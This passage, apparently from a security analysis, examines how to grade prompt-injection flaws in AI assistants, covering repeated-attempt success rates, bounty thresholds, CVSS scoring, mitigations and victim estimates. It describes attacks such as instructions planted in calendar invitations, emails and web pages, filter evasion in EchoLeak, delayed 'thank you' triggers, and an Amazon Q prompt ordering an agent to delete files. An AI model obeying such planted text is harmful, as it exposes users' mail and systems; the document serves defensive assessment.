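The most likely reason is that the single-attempt rate averages scenarios of unequal difficulty. Suppose an attack works 10% of the time in half the scenarios and never in the other half. The average is 5%, so the formula gives a 99% chance of success within 100 attempts. But the attacker would succeed in nearly all of the first half and none of the second, or about 50% overall. For Opus 4.6, the formula gives a 79% chance of success within eight attempts, while the attackers in the test came close to that rate only after 200.

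The formula can also give too low a figure, because an attacker who sees why an attempt failed can improve the next one. But he seldom sees this when attacking a stranger's assistant, since he usually learns only of the successes, when the mail arrives. The developer can also learn from failed attempts, and may block the text before the attacker sends the twentieth email. If the software makes no random choices and the prompt is identical each time, an attack that fails once will always fail.

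In the competition, successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts for every model, including the most resistant. The participants as a group hadn't run out of working ideas by the end. But they kept changing their texts and scenarios, so the steady rate doesn't show that one fixed text would keep working against one target.

#### One victim or many

The same formula applies when the attacker tries once on each of many people, but it then gives the chance that the attack works on at least one of them. If 100 people each face the 5% attack once, the chance that at least one of them loses her mail is over 99%, although each person's own chance is still 5%.

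An attacker who wants one executive's mail therefore has to try repeatedly, and a single fixed obstacle in her setup could defeat every attempt. An attacker who would accept anyone's mail can move on to the next person. His success still depends on the model and filters that all the product's users share, so an update could stop the attack for all 100 people on the same day. The number of victims he can expect depends on exposure and belongs in the assessment of risk.

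### Recent results from Anthropic and OpenAI

Schneier quotes the Opus 5 system card's comparison of several models on the Gray Swan benchmark. Attackers succeeded within 15 attempts in 2.0% of cases for Anthropic's Opus 5, 2.6% for its Mythos 5 and 5.9% for its Sonnet 5. Among other developers' models, Meta's Muse Spark had the lowest rate, at 16.5%. The rate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 20.0%, barely lower than the 20.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.5.

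Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the newer Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every injection test. Anthropic also says the model is more likely than previous ones to follow malicious instructions, so the improvement isn't uniform. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), simply describes the model as more resistant than Opus 5.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a Gray Swan test with 1,810 attacks selected from competitions held earlier in the year. Averaged across scenarios, the estimated chance of at least one success within 15 attempts was 8.5% for Astra with its safeguards enabled and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

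GPT-5.6 Sol has two published rates, 20.0% and 27.0%, both from Gray Swan tests with 15 attempts. The developers may have used different selections of attacks or different settings. It is therefore safer to compare rates within a single system card than across cards, and Astra's 8.5% and Opus 5's 2.0% don't establish that Astra is four times as easy to attack.

OpenAI also tested Astra with GPT-Red, its own automated attacker. The share of indirect injections that succeeded fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, a factor of about 18. On the Gray Swan benchmark, the improvement was only about threefold. The two measures differ, since the first is a rate per attempt and the second allows 15 attempts. Another likely reason for the gap is that OpenAI also used GPT-Red to train the model, and a model may do best against the kind of attacker used in its training.

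Comparisons between models can also mislead because a low success rate might reflect either a resistant model or an attacker poorly suited to it. For the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan used Shade, an automated attacker that writes injections for recorded agent sessions. The test replayed each of 85 sessions from the point where an outsider could have planted text, and counted a success if the model carried out the attacker's objective. Shade had trained against Claude models, so its attacks may be better suited to Claude than to Beam, and the report advises caution in comparing the two.

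In a 2025 test of browser agents, Anthropic gave its adaptive attacker 100 attempts per environment. With the company's newest safeguards, 1.4% of attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded, down from 8.0% for the model alone. Those are shares of all attacks, so the share of environments in which at least one attack worked could have been much larger. The per-attempt rate for the later Opus 4.8 was 31.5% without safeguards, according to VentureBeat, and 0.5% with them. Anthropic probably made the test harder in between, since it would be odd for a model released months later to be about four times as easy to attack.

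The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that by July 2026 the rate for Opus 5 was zero across 129 browser scenarios. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because even if 2.3% of all comparable scenarios were vulnerable, a random sample of 129 would miss every one of them about 5% of the time. Dziemian and colleagues also cite work from 2025 in which attackers who adapted to the defences got past them easily, even though the reported attack success rates were zero.

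The success rate can change even within the same product. Some models have a setting that lets them "think", or write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. In the rerun of the competition's attacks, 30% succeeded against Kimi K2 with thinking on and 35% with it off. For Opus 4.8 in the browser, with safeguards, turning thinking off instead reduced the rate from 0.5% to zero. A researcher who reports a rate should record this setting along with the model version.

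### How well can a small test enforce a 50% bar?

OpenAI's announcement doesn't specify a number of trials, so a busy triager might settle on ten. An attack with a true success rate of 40% would have about a 37% chance of succeeding at least five times and wrongly passing the 50% bar. An attack with a true rate of 60% would have about a 17% chance of wrongly failing.

| True success rate | Passes with 10 trials | Passes with 20 trials | Passes with 100 trials |
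|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 15% | 5% | Almost never |
| 40% | 37% | 24% | 3% |
| 50% | 62% | 59% | 54% |
| 60% | 83% | 87% | 98% |
| 70% | 95% | 98% | Almost always |

A hundred trials can distinguish a 40% success rate from a 60% one quite reliably. No practical number of trials will distinguish 49% from 51%, but an error there matters little because the two attacks are about equally dangerous.

The finder can also repeat the whole test. If he runs three sets of ten trials on the 40% attack, the chance that at least one set reaches five successes is about 75%, and he can submit that set in good faith if he thinks of the others as practice. A bounty programme can prevent this by asking for the results of every trial or by running its own trials.

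Low success rates are especially uncertain when measured in only a few trials. If an attack succeeds once in twenty trials, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 0.1% to 25%. A triager who makes ten attempts at an attack that works 5% of the time has a 60% chance of seeing every attempt fail, so failing to reproduce it is very weak evidence that the finder was wrong.

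Repeating an attack under the same conditions, however many times, measures only the randomness in the model's output. An attack might work in all ten runs on the finder's account, with the finder's wording and an empty conversation history, but only one time in five for ordinary users. To estimate the rate for users, the tester has to vary the request and the surrounding content as users would.

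#### The case for a bar

A triager's best reason for requiring a minimum success rate is that fixes for less reliable attacks take more runs to check. Suppose an attack worked half the time before engineers changed something. If it then fails five times in a row, the fix has probably worked, because an attack that still worked half the time would fail that often in a row only 3% of the time. For an attack that worked 5% of the time, it takes 59 failures in a row to bring that chance below 5%, and for one that worked 1% of the time, it takes 299. If each run involves a browser session and a mailbox that someone has to reset, a bounty team can't do this for every report.

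A minimum success rate also keeps out flukes. Every model in the competition was successfully attacked by at least one participant, and a programme that paid for any single success would attract people who run thousands of random variations and submit whatever happened to work. The engineers would learn little from most of these reports beyond the fact that LLMs can mistake text for instructions, which they already know.

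Attacks on resistant models can still meet a 50% bar. The reruns suggest that many attacks on the Claude and GPT models would, although participants' overall success rates on those models were low. Finders may need to spend longer refining an attack before submitting it, which is part of what the triager wants.

#### The case against it

Dziemian and colleagues argue that even low success rates are a meaningful risk where agents process thousands of outside inputs a day. That daily total overstates the danger because most of the inputs are harmless. The danger depends on how many planted texts the agents read, and attackers can choose that number where texts are easy to plant.

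Requiring a minimum success rate per attempt can put attacks in the wrong order. An attack that gets only one try and works half the time may qualify, while one that works 5% of the time but reaches the victim in twenty automatic emails does not, even though its overall chance of success is 64% if the attempts are independent. A programme could avoid this by setting the minimum for a realistic series of attempts. If it required a 50% chance of success within 15 attempts on one victim, the 5% attack would just pass, at 54%. The triager would have to check that the attacker really could make 15 attempts, and the rule would be harder to explain to finders.

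The per-attempt bar is still a defensible way to ration a bounty team's time. But it becomes misleading if a developer treats flaws below the bar as less severe, because an attack that works 5% of the time, when it succeeds, loses the victim the same mail as one that works 50% of the time.

### Using the rate in a grade

A success rate is mostly a measure of risk, not severity, so the grader should not change the impact values because an attack works only some of the time. The grader should state the rate beside the score, with the model version, the date and the settings. For example, "three of sixty attempts, Opus 5.5, thinking on, fresh session each time" is far more useful to an engineer than "unreliable".

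When a grader must reduce the success rate to one of two values, as with attack complexity in CVSS 3.1 or attack requirements in 4.0, they can consider how easily the attacker can try again. The browser attack gets one attempt per visit and needs the victim's help each time, so at a 5% success rate it is reasonable to choose the value that lowers the score. That choice is harder to justify when the same text is in automatically summarised mail, because the attacker can resend it with almost no effort and the victim may never notice the failures.

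The same test applies after a partial fix. If new training cuts the success rate from 5% to 1% per email, an attacker who sends twenty emails has an 18% chance of succeeding at least once, down from 64%. Sending a hundred emails raises the chance back to 63%, unless the developer also limits how many the assistant will read or detects the failed attempts.

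## Do built-in mitigations lower the severity?

Developers defend assistants by training the model to obey planted text less often, filtering incoming text, asking users to confirm risky actions, restricting what the assistant can access and blocking routes by which data could leave. These defences affect a severity grade differently because some change how often an attack works and others change what the attacker gains.

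| Type of mitigation | In the browser example | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Lowers the chance of compliance | Training against planted instructions, or a filter that scans pages for them | How often the mail leaves |
| Adds a human step | A prompt that asks "Send this email?" | Whether the user gets a chance to stop the attack |
| Caps the harm | No mailbox access while the assistant reads web pages, or no sending to unknown addresses | What the attacker gets when the model obeys him |

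### Probabilistic and deterministic defences

Microsoft (2025), describing its own products, distinguishes probabilistic defences from deterministic ones. Probabilistic defences make an attack less likely to work but may miss some instances, while deterministic defences guarantee that "a particular attack will not succeed", even if the underlying model is unpredictable.

Training, filters and Spotlighting are all probabilistic defenses. Spotlighting is a Microsoft technique that marks outside text so the model can tell it from the user's request. The developer can put a random delimiter around a web page, insert a special character between its words, or convert the page into an encoding the model can still read. In each case, the developer also gives the model standing instructions not to obey the marked text. Microsoft also uses Prompt Shields, a classifier trained on known injections in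 several languages, to catch planted instructions before they influence the answer.

Microsoft expects some injections to get past these defences and tries to design its products so that those injections do no harm. After the researcher Johann Rehberger reported that an injection could leak data through an image URL, the company blocked that route and then others, such as certain untrusted links. Customers can also label files that Copilot must not summarise.

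A deterministic guarantee covers only the attack that the engineers anticipated. Microsoft already restricted images to approved addresses when the EchoLeak researchers found a Teams service that would forward their request. Some routes are hard to anticipate. For example, if an outsider can observe whether an assistant has used a certain tool, planted text can leak one bit of information by controlling whether the assistant uses it. A grader therefore needs to know which other routes remain open before lowering the severity because of a block.

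Confirmation prompts don't fit neatly into either category. Software can guarantee that no email is sent without a click, but not that the user will read the request first. Microsoft relies on explicit consent where it can't sufficiently detect or prevent the harm. In Outlook, Copilot can draft a message, but the user has to approve and send it. In its developer guidance, Microsoft describes asking users to confirm risky actions as the "last line of defense", which seems right because people readily approve routine requests.

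### What CVSS lets a grader credit

FIRST tells graders to assume that the attacker knows the product's default defences, such as built-in firewalls and rate limits. A developer therefore can't claim a lower score by arguing that outsiders don't know how an injection filter works.

CVSS versions differ in how they treat the effort of getting past a defence. CERT/CC's *Attack Complexity* lists successive definitions of the metric, which has narrowed over time. Under the earliest definition, an attack could count as highly complex because it needed an unusual configuration, a race condition or a victim who opened an email. Version 3.1 has a separate metric for what the victim must do and no longer counts configuration settings as complexity.

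Version 3.1 gave the same reduction for race conditions as for protections such as address randomisation, which places a program's data at unpredictable points in memory. Bypassing such a protection takes much more skill than repeating an attack until it wins a race, so FIRST moved race conditions to attack requirements in version 4.0.

A mitigation that limits harm affects the impact metrics instead. FIRST tells graders to count only an outcome they are confident the attacker can achieve. If the browser assistant can't open the mailbox or can't send anything out, the attacker gets no mail, so the confidentiality impact is "None".

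The grader also has to check whether the mitigation is always on, because graders calculate base scores by assuming whatever configuration the attack needs. The user guide for version 3.1 (FIRST, 2019) limits this assumption to reasonable configurations, which excludes any that deliberately make the product vulnerable, for example by disabling security features, or that contradict the vendor's documentation. If the attack works only after someone disables the browser's outbound block, the grader can still credit the block. If users routinely add new destinations to a permitted list, the grader may have to assume the list includes one useful to the attacker.

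The file labels in Copilot probably belong in the environmental metrics, since they protect only the organisations that apply them.

### Does an injection filter raise the complexity?

EchoLeak's planted email got past Microsoft's injection filter, yet Microsoft and the NVD both rated the attack's complexity low. This is defensible under version 3.1, where low complexity means the attacker can expect repeatable success. Once the researchers had found a wording that passed the filter, they could use it again. A high complexity rating would have lowered Microsoft's score from 9.3 to 7.5 and the NVD's from 7.5 to 5.9.

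Those scores don't settle the question for version 4.0, where the argument for high complexity is better. The filter is part of the product, its main purpose is security, and the attacker had to evade it. One of FIRST's examples of high complexity is getting around data execution prevention, which stops a computer from running stored data as code. An attacker can write that bypass into an exploit once and use it against many targets, so a reusable wording doesn't by itself make the complexity low. However, complexity is low when an attack needs no "target-specific circumvention", and a single wording might pass the same filter at every company that uses the product.

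Under the 4.0 definition, complexity is high only if the attack always fails when the attacker does nothing to overcome the defence. A grader can test this by submitting a crude version of the injection, with the same goal but no disguise. If the filter stops the crude version every time but the finder's version gets through, a high rating is reasonable. If the crude version also gets through, complexity should stay low.

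Model training usually fails this test because a model that obeys planted text one time in twenty will sometimes obey even the crude version of an attack. Unreliable compliance therefore fits attack requirements better. Filters differ because a classifier may catch some attacks and miss others, but it will normally give the same verdict each time it sees the same text.

If graders credit filters in this way, a developer could ship a filter that blocks only the most obvious phrases and get lower scores for every injection that evades it. In version 4.0, rating complexity as high lowers the score of the browser attack with passive interaction from 7.1 to 6.0, which changes its severity from high to medium. Graders can guard against this by rating complexity as low when a trivial rewording gets past the filter, since low complexity covers attacks that need no "measurable action" from the attacker.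 But FIRST doesn't define how much rewording counts as measurable action, so two careful graders could disagree.

### Gemini before and after mitigation

Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, graded threats to users of Google's Gemini assistants twice, first as they found them and then with mitigations in place. They planted instructions in calendar invitation titles, email subject lines and shared documents. The instructions took effect when the user asked about her meetings, mail or files, or in some cases later typed "thanks".

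The method, adapted from the car cybersecurity standard ISO/SAE 21434, gives each threat an impact level and a likelihood. The impact level is set by the worst of the threat's financial, operational, safety and privacy effects, so losing emails has a critical impact even if nothing else happens. The likelihood is the average of six factors scored from 0 to 3. A matrix combines the two into a risk level from very low to critical.

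For most of the threats, the likelihood factors come out as follows:

| Factor | What earns a 3 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment | A laptop or phone is enough | 3 | 1 |
| Expertise | A layman could do it | 2 | 1 |
| Window of opportunity | The attack works at any time | 3 | 3 |
| Knowledge | Public information is enough | 2 | 0 |
| Preparation time | Less than a day | 3 | 0 |
| User interaction | None | 2 | 2 |
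| Average | | 2.5, very likely | 1.17, unlikely |

User interaction has a modest effect in this method. A request that users make often, such as asking for the day's meetings, scores 2 instead of 3, which lowers the average by only 0.17. A less common request scores 1. An attack that needs extensive help from the victim, such as typing details into a phishing page, scores 0.

Before mitigation, four of the 14 threats were rated critical, two very high, four high, three medium and one low. The critical ones were stealing emails, streaming video of the victim through Zoom, opening the windows of her home, and a worm that would spread by email. The abstract gives the share rated high to critical as 73%, but ten of 14 is 71%. The higher figure probably comes from counting video streaming twice, because the results table lists its two delivery routes separately.

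After mitigation, six threats were medium, four low and four very low. This looks like strong evidence that defences lower the grade, but Nassi and colleagues didn't repeat the attacks. They estimated how hard the attacks would become if an assistant had five defences that they propose:

- keeping each agent's context separate from the others';
- checking inputs and outputs with fixed rules;
- comparing the assistant's behaviour with and without the outside text;
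- asking the user to confirm operations that involve outside data;
- preventing one request from setting off a chain of tools.

The assessors assumed that, with the mitigations in place, an attacker would need an AI expert, a cluster of graphics processors, detailed knowledge of the defences and several months. The impact ratings stayed the same, so the severity fell only because these assumptions made an attack less likely.

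The result is also sensitive to small changes. The new average is 1.17, just below the 1.2 cut-off between "unlikely" and "moderately likely". If the attacker needed one specialised server instead of a cluster, the average would be 1.33 and all six medium threats would become high. The equipment assumption is open to doubt, because the EchoLeak researchers got past Microsoft's filter by wording an email as if for a human reader, which takes no special hardware.

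One existing safeguard in Gemini did not stop the attacks. Only a central model could launch the agents that control the calendar, the home and other services, so the calendar agent couldn't open a window itself. But the central model received the calendar agent's output, which included planted instructions to wait for the user to say "thank you" and then use the home agent. A grader using CVSS 4.0 could count this as evading a built-in defence and mark attack complexity as high, but the safeguard would not reduce the impact.

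In a statement printed with Nassi and colleagues' paper, Google says it responded by adding confirmations for sensitive operations, improving its removal of suspicious links and introducing a classifier for malicious instructions. Google reran the original prompts and many variations in internal tests and considers the defences robust against the reported attacks. But Miggo published its own attack through a calendar invitation five months after the paper, which suggests that Google had not fully closed that route.

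### When the condition isn't a defence

Graders sometimes call a condition "mitigating" when it is only a requirement for the attack. Drupal is a system for running websites, and its security advisory *AI (Artificial Intelligence)* (2026) covers an add-on whose chatbot didn't clean its output well enough to prevent cross-site scripting. The advisory describes the flaw as "mitigated" because the attacker must carry out a prompt injection through the site's editorial content.

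Drupal graded the flaw "moderately critical", with 10 points out of 25. The injection most likely counted towards the access complexity rating of "Complex or highly specific". But the attacker also needs administrator permissions, and only uncommon configurations are vulnerable, so the grade doesn't show how much the injection lowered it. Under CVSS, the uncommon configuration wouldn't lower the base score if it was reasonable.

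The need for a prompt injection should lower the severity grade somewhat if the model often resists injected instructions. If the model usually obeys them, planting an instruction in an article is barely harder than planting the malicious script directly, so the extra step protects almost nobody. A grader has to test the site's model to know how often it resists, and different sites may well use different models.

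TechRadar's *IBM's AI 'Bob' could be manipulated to download and execute malware* reports that the security firm PromptArmor tested a beta version of IBM's coding agent Bob and found that planted text could make it run malicious scripts. The attack worked only if the user had chosen "always allow" for a command. TechRadar called this condition "quite the stretch" and doubted that the permission would be on by default.

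A CVSS grader would ask whether "always allow" is a reasonable configuration. A user who picks an option the product offers, perhaps after repeatedly approving the same harmless command, is arguably using the product as intended. In that case, the grader assumes the setting is on, and the base score doesn't fall. If IBM's documentation told users never to choose "always allow", or if choosing it switched off every check, the grader could treat that choice as disabling a security feature.

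What the permission covers also matters. A user might allow one familiar command, which an attacker then finds a way to misuse, or allow every command the agent could run. Many more people would allow one command than all of them. In either case, the earlier approval doesn't let the user stop the attack when it happens, so the grader shouldn't count it as user interaction in the attack.

### Grading when no complete fix exists

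David C of the National Cyber Security Centre doubts that prompt injection will ever be completely fixed. He says organisations have to manage the residual risk through design and operation, and he warns against products that claim to "stop" prompt injection. He advises that an LLM may be the wrong tool if an organisation can't tolerate the remaining risk.

He therefore prefers deterministic safeguards that limit what the system can do. He cites one proposal, from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model's privileges should drop to those of the person whose text it is processing. The browser assistant would then lose access to the mailbox as soon as it read a stranger's page, and the attack would fail whatever the page contained. However, the user could no longer ask the assistant to compare a page with an email in one request.

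If David C is right, a severity grade should assume that the model will sometimes obey injected instructions, and should depend mainly on what its tools would then let the attacker do. Retraining the model in response to a report reduces the risk, but the same harm remains possible with another wording. Removing the assistant's access to the mailbox reduces the severity.

An assistant that obeys one planted page in a thousand would get the same severity grade as one that obeys them all, although it is plainly safer to use. One could object that this gives developers too little credit, but the risk assessment can reflect the full difference, whereas the severity grade has only two values for complexity.

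Tests of models released in 2026 still found some successful injections, so David C's advice to plan for residual risk still holds.

### The browser attack with each mitigation added

Suppose the browser has none of these defences and the hidden text works every time a visitor asks for a summary. If the visit and the request together count as passive interaction, the attack gets the grades in the first row below. Under the method Nassi and colleagues used for Gemini, it is critical because the attacker steals emails using a laptop, public information and a common user request.

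| Mitigation added | CVSS 3.1 | CVSS 4.0 | Microsoft's AI bug bar | Gemini study's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.5, medium | 7.1, high | Important | Critical |
| Training cuts the success rate to one in twenty | 5.3, medium | 6.0, medium | Important | Critical |
| A filter that the attacker manages to evade | 6.5, medium | 6.0, medium | Important | Very high |
| A confirmation prompt before sending | 6.5, medium | 6.9, medium | Important | Critical |
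| Access only to mail that isn't sensitive | 4.3, medium | 5.3, medium | Important | Medium |
| A complete block on sending data out | 0 | 0 | No level listed | Low |

The scores for training assume that the grader treats the model's unreliable compliance as high complexity in version 3.1 and as an attack requirement in 4.0, since the attacker gets only one attempt per visit. Further training that cut the compliance rate to one in a thousand wouldn't change any of the grades, unless Microsoft's triagers lowered theirs because the flaw was harder to exploit. The Gemini study's method has no factor for success rate, so training affects the grade there only if it forces the attacker to use more skill, time or equipment.

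The 4.0 score assumes that the filter blocks the crude version of the attack. The "very high" rating assumes that an AI expert would need up to a month to evade the filter. If a competent amateur could evade it in an afternoon, the severity rating would stay critical.

The confirmation prompt has little effect on the severity grade because the attack already needs the user to take part. Adding the prompt to an assistant that summarised incoming mail automatically would have a larger effect. The score would fall from 7.5 to 6.5 under CVSS 3.1 and from 8.7 to 6.9 under CVSS 4.0, and Microsoft's level would fall from critical to important. The same prompt therefore lowers the grade much more in one product than in the other, even if users of both approve its requests equally often.

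Restricting the assistant to mail that isn't sensitive lowers both CVSS scores because the confidentiality impact falls from high to low. Microsoft's level doesn't change, since its levels for prompt injection don't depend on how sensitive the stolen data is.

If the developer adds any of these defences after receiving the report, the lower score applies only to the updated browser. FIRST allows separate base scores for different versions of a product, so the public record can keep the original score for users who haven't updated.

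An attack scores 0 only if the mitigation blocks every route. If the assistant can't send mail but can still display a link with the user's messages encoded in the address, the attacker needs only one more click from the user. The attack then scores 6.5 again under version 3.1, which has no lower value for an additional click, and 6.9 under version 4.0 if the grader counts that click as active interaction.

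## How does the number of exposed users enter the judgement?

The browser attack gets the same CVSS base score whether the browser has ten users or a billion. The score describes a flaw in a product, and each customer uses it to decide what to do about its own copy. A firm with 50 employees could lose the same mail no matter how many other firms run the browser. NIST warns users of its vulnerability database that CVSS "is not a measure of risk". FIRST leaves organisations to weigh the number of affected customers separately, along with legal duties and financial losses.

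No base metric reflects the number of potential victims, though one does reflect the number of potential attackers. FIRST rates a network attack as more severe than one that needs physical access because more people can attempt it.

The developer needs to know how many users a flaw exposes because it is responsible for all of them. It may have to choose between fixing a medium-severity flaw in a browser with a billion users and a high-severity one in a product that hardly anyone runs. Google's bounty tiers partly reflect this concern. Exposure can also grow after a flaw has been graded. Help Net Security describes a 2025 survey of 51 chief information officers of American states and territories, in which 82% said that employees used generative AI in their daily work, up from 53% a year earlier. These percentages count officials, not employees, but a flaw in an assistant that those employees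 used would have kept the same base score over that year.

### Automatable and Value Density

Two supplemental metrics in CVSS 4.0 concern exposure but do not change the score. "Automatable" records whether an attacker can reliably automate the attack across many targets, from finding them to delivering the attack and exploiting the flaw. "Value Density" describes what the attacker gains from one success. CERT/CC's *Value Density (CVSS)* defines the value as "diffuse" if a single success yields relatively little and "concentrated" if the system is rich in resources, as systems run by professional operators often are.

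FIRST's example of diffuse value is an attack on a single email client (reproduced in the code library docs.rs' *cvss 2.2.0*). The browser attack fits this example well, since each success yields one person's mail. EchoLeak is less clear, because professional operators run Microsoft 365 Copilot, which can search an employee's files and chats as well as her mail. But one success gave the attacker only what one employee could see, so "diffuse" seems right unless she had unusually wide access.

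Whether the browser attack counts as automatable depends on how the grader treats the actions the victim must take. A program can buy advertisements or send links to thousands of people, but it can't make anyone click or ask for a summary. CISA rated EchoLeak automatable, although that attack had to wait for each employee to ask a question. CISA evidently didn't regard a routine command as an obstacle to automation, but it might still regard the need to lure someone into clicking as one.

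### What CISA's decision tree advises on EchoLeak

CERT/CC used both metrics in its own method, Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), before proposing them for CVSS, according to its *Correspondence between Automatable v2.0.0, Value Density v1.0.0, and CVSS v4*. SSVC produces a recommended action instead of a score. The grader answers a few questions in order, and each combination of answers leads to one action.

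CISA's version has four questions:

- Is there no known exploitation, a public proof of concept or active exploitation?
- Can attackers automate the attack?
- Is the technical impact partial, or total, meaning that the attacker gains full control of the software or all the information in it?
- Is the product's importance to the organisation's mission and to public well-being low, medium or high?

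The mildest recommendation is "Track", which means fixing the flaw on the normal update schedule. "Track*" adds closer monitoring. "Attend" means involving supervisors and fixing the flaw sooner than usual, and "Act" means involving the organisation's leaders and fixing it as soon as possible.

OpenCVE's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2025) reproduces CISA's answers for EchoLeak, dated 11 June 2025, the day Microsoft published the flaw. CISA recorded no exploitation, "yes" for automatable and a partial technical impact. The entry has no answer on importance, which differs between organisations, so it doesn't include a recommendation. The tree supplies one for each level of importance:

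| Exploitation of an automatable flaw with partial impact | Low importance | Medium importance | High importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (CISA's answer for EchoLeak) | Track | Track | Attend |
| Public proof of concept | Track | Track | Attend |
| Active | Attend | Attend | Act |

Most organisations would therefore have handled EchoLeak on their normal schedule, even though Microsoft rated it critical, with a score of 9.3. Treating the researchers' detailed write-up as a public proof of concept would not have changed the recommendation, but evidence of a real attack would have.

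The GitLab flaw shows how strongly automation affects the recommendation. CISA rated its technical impact as total, worse than EchoLeak's, but judged that attackers couldn't automate it. In the tree, that combination leads to "Track" at low and medium importance and only "Track*" at high importance. EchoLeak gets the more urgent "Attend" at high importance because it is automatable.

The tree has no question about how many people use a product. It uses whether an attack can be automated as a proxy for the number of targets, and importance as a proxy for the value of what they hold. This works for a customer, who can judge how much it depends on Copilot. These questions don't help a developer compare an automatable flaw in a popular product with one in an obscure product, unless the developer counts a large user base as importance to the public.

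### Exploit prediction and the list of exploited flaws

FIRST also runs the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which estimates the probability that someone will try to exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. It uses a statistical model trained on attack attempts that security companies have recorded.

OpenCVE shows EchoLeak's estimated probability of exploitation rising from 0.13% to 0.37% in July 2025. A copy of the record saved after February 2026 gives 11.3%, about ninety times the lowest figure. The rise could be due to new attack data, newly published material about the flaw or a change in the model that produces the estimate, but the record doesn't show which.

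EPSS predicts whether attackers will try to exploit a vulnerability, not how many users they will harm. Microsoft had already fixed EchoLeak on its servers, so even correctly predicted new attempts would cause few or no losses. The model may also be poorly suited to this kind of attack, because much of its training data comes from sensors that detect known attack traffic, and an email worded for a human reader contains little for them to detect.

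CISA keeps a separate catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used, called Known Exploited Vulnerabilities. EchoLeak isn't in it, which is consistent with Microsoft's statement that it knew of no attack on customers. The catalogue does include flaws in AI software, such as CVE-2025-3248 in Langflow, a tool for building AI agents. But outsiders could use that flaw to run code through an unprotected web address, without getting a model to follow planted text.

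Searching the catalogue by type of weakness doesn't reliably find prompt injections. Microsoft originally filed EchoLeak under CWE-77, a class for command injection, so a search for CWE-1427, the class for prompt injection, would have missed it even if CISA had listed it. CISA also requires a clear remedy before it lists a flaw, usually an update that customers can install. A flaw in a hosted assistant could therefore stay off the list even after a real theft, because the developer had already fixed it, leaving customers nothing to do.

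### From people reached to victims

None of these measures gives a number of victims. A developer can make a rough estimate by multiplying four figures:

Expected victims = people reached × share lured × share giving the trigger command × success rate

Each share applies only to users who got past the previous step. For example, the share giving the trigger command is the share of the page's visitors who ask for a summary while on it, not the share of users who ever ask for one.

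Suppose, using invented figures, that the attacker's link reaches a million users of the browser. One in a thousand opens it, 30% of those ask for a summary of the page, and the model obeys the hidden text in 5% of those cases. If the attacker emails the text instead, recipients don't have to open a link. The text is already in the mailbox, and a routine question leads the assistant to retrieve it for 10% of recipients.

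| Step | Browser attack | Emailed attack |
|---|---|---|
| People reached | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Follow the lure | 0.1%, or 1,000 people | No lure needed |
| Give the trigger command | 30%, or 300 people | 10%, or 100,000 people |
| Attack succeeds | 5% | 5% |
| Expected victims | 15 | 5,000 |

The emailed attack has over 300 times as many victims, yet both attacks could score 6.0 under CVSS 4.0. A grader would reach that score for each by marking user interaction as passive and attack requirements as present, and recording harm only to confidentiality.

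The browser attack would match the emailed one only if a third of the people who saw the link followed it. That is slightly more than the best lure achieved in the hospital phishing trial. An attacker is unlikely to reach that rate with an advertisement, but might by messaging the colleagues of someone whose account he had already taken over.

The estimate starts with the number of people an attack reaches, which can be smaller than the number of users. A browser may have a billion users, but an attacker has to pay for advertisements or send messages to reach each group of them, and mail providers tend to notice a million copies of the same email. The number of users still matters because it limits how far an attack can spread, and a larger number makes the product more attractive to attackers.

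#### Which figure matters most

Doubling any of the four figures doubles the result, so the least certain figure could change the estimate the most. The table varies one figure at a time across a range that seems plausible.

| Figure | Value used | Plausible range | Expected victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| People reached | 1,000,000 | 300,000 to 3,000,000 | 4.5 to 45 |
| Share lured | 0.1% | 0.01% to 10% | 1.5 to 1,500 |
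| Share giving the trigger command | 30% | 3% to 90% | 1.5 to 45 |
| Success rate | 5% | 0.5% to 50% | 1.5 to 150 |

How often the lure works is the most uncertain factor. In the hospital trial, the best lure worked about 17 times as often as the worst, and those were all emails to staff at one employer. A link in an advertisement could do far worse, since people scroll past most advertisements. The range for the injection's success rate follows the published results for Claude Opus 4.5. The share of visitors who give the trigger command by asking for a summary can't be much higher than the value used, because it can't exceed 100%.

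Testing can narrow the uncertainty about the success rate. If the attack works in five of a hundred trials, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.6% to 11.3%, so the estimate for the browser attack runs from about 5 to 34 victims. A developer could also run a simulated campaign to measure how often a lure works, but the attacker might then write a better one.

For the emailed attack, the success rate is the most uncertain figure until someone tests it. A success rate of 0.5% to 50% would mean 500 to 50,000 victims. After testing, the retrieval rate probably matters more. Aim Labs gave no retrieval rate for EchoLeak, and anything from 1% to 50% seems possible, which would mean 500 to 25,000 victims.

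The assistant can also retrieve the emailed text more than once, and each retrieval is another chance for the attack to work. If it retrieved the text five times for each of the 100,000 people, with an independent 5% chance of success each time, about 23% of them would lose their mail, raising the estimate from 5,000 to roughly 22,600. Repetition would add less to the estimate for the browser attack, because few people return to a stranger's page and ask for another summary.

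People can get the estimate they want by choosing the figures that go into it. The browser attack has 0.0045 expected victims if every figure in the table is at its lowest, and 135,000 if every figure is at its highest. A developer who cites such an estimate to play down a report should publish all four figures so that the finder can dispute each one.

The estimate also counts all victims equally. Fifteen stolen mailboxes could belong to people who mostly receive newsletters, or to the partners of a law firm. An attacker who wants one firm's mail can choose whom to target and tailor the lure to them. Such an attack reaches fewer people, but a larger share of them fall for it and each stolen mailbox is more valuable to the attacker.

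### One server, every user

When a service runs on its developer's servers, as Microsoft 365 Copilot and Gemini do, a new flaw can affect every user of the feature at once, and customers usually can't avoid it by staying on an older version. The developer can repair it just as quickly, as Microsoft did with EchoLeak. After GeminiJack, Google separated Vertex AI Search from Gemini Enterprise, according to Help Net Security.

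Software on users' own machines takes longer to repair. In July 2025, an update to Amazon's Q extension for a popular code editor contained a prompt with instructions for the AI agent to delete files, shut down servers and remove cloud data. Amazon issued a patch two days later, but it protected programmers only once it reached their machines.

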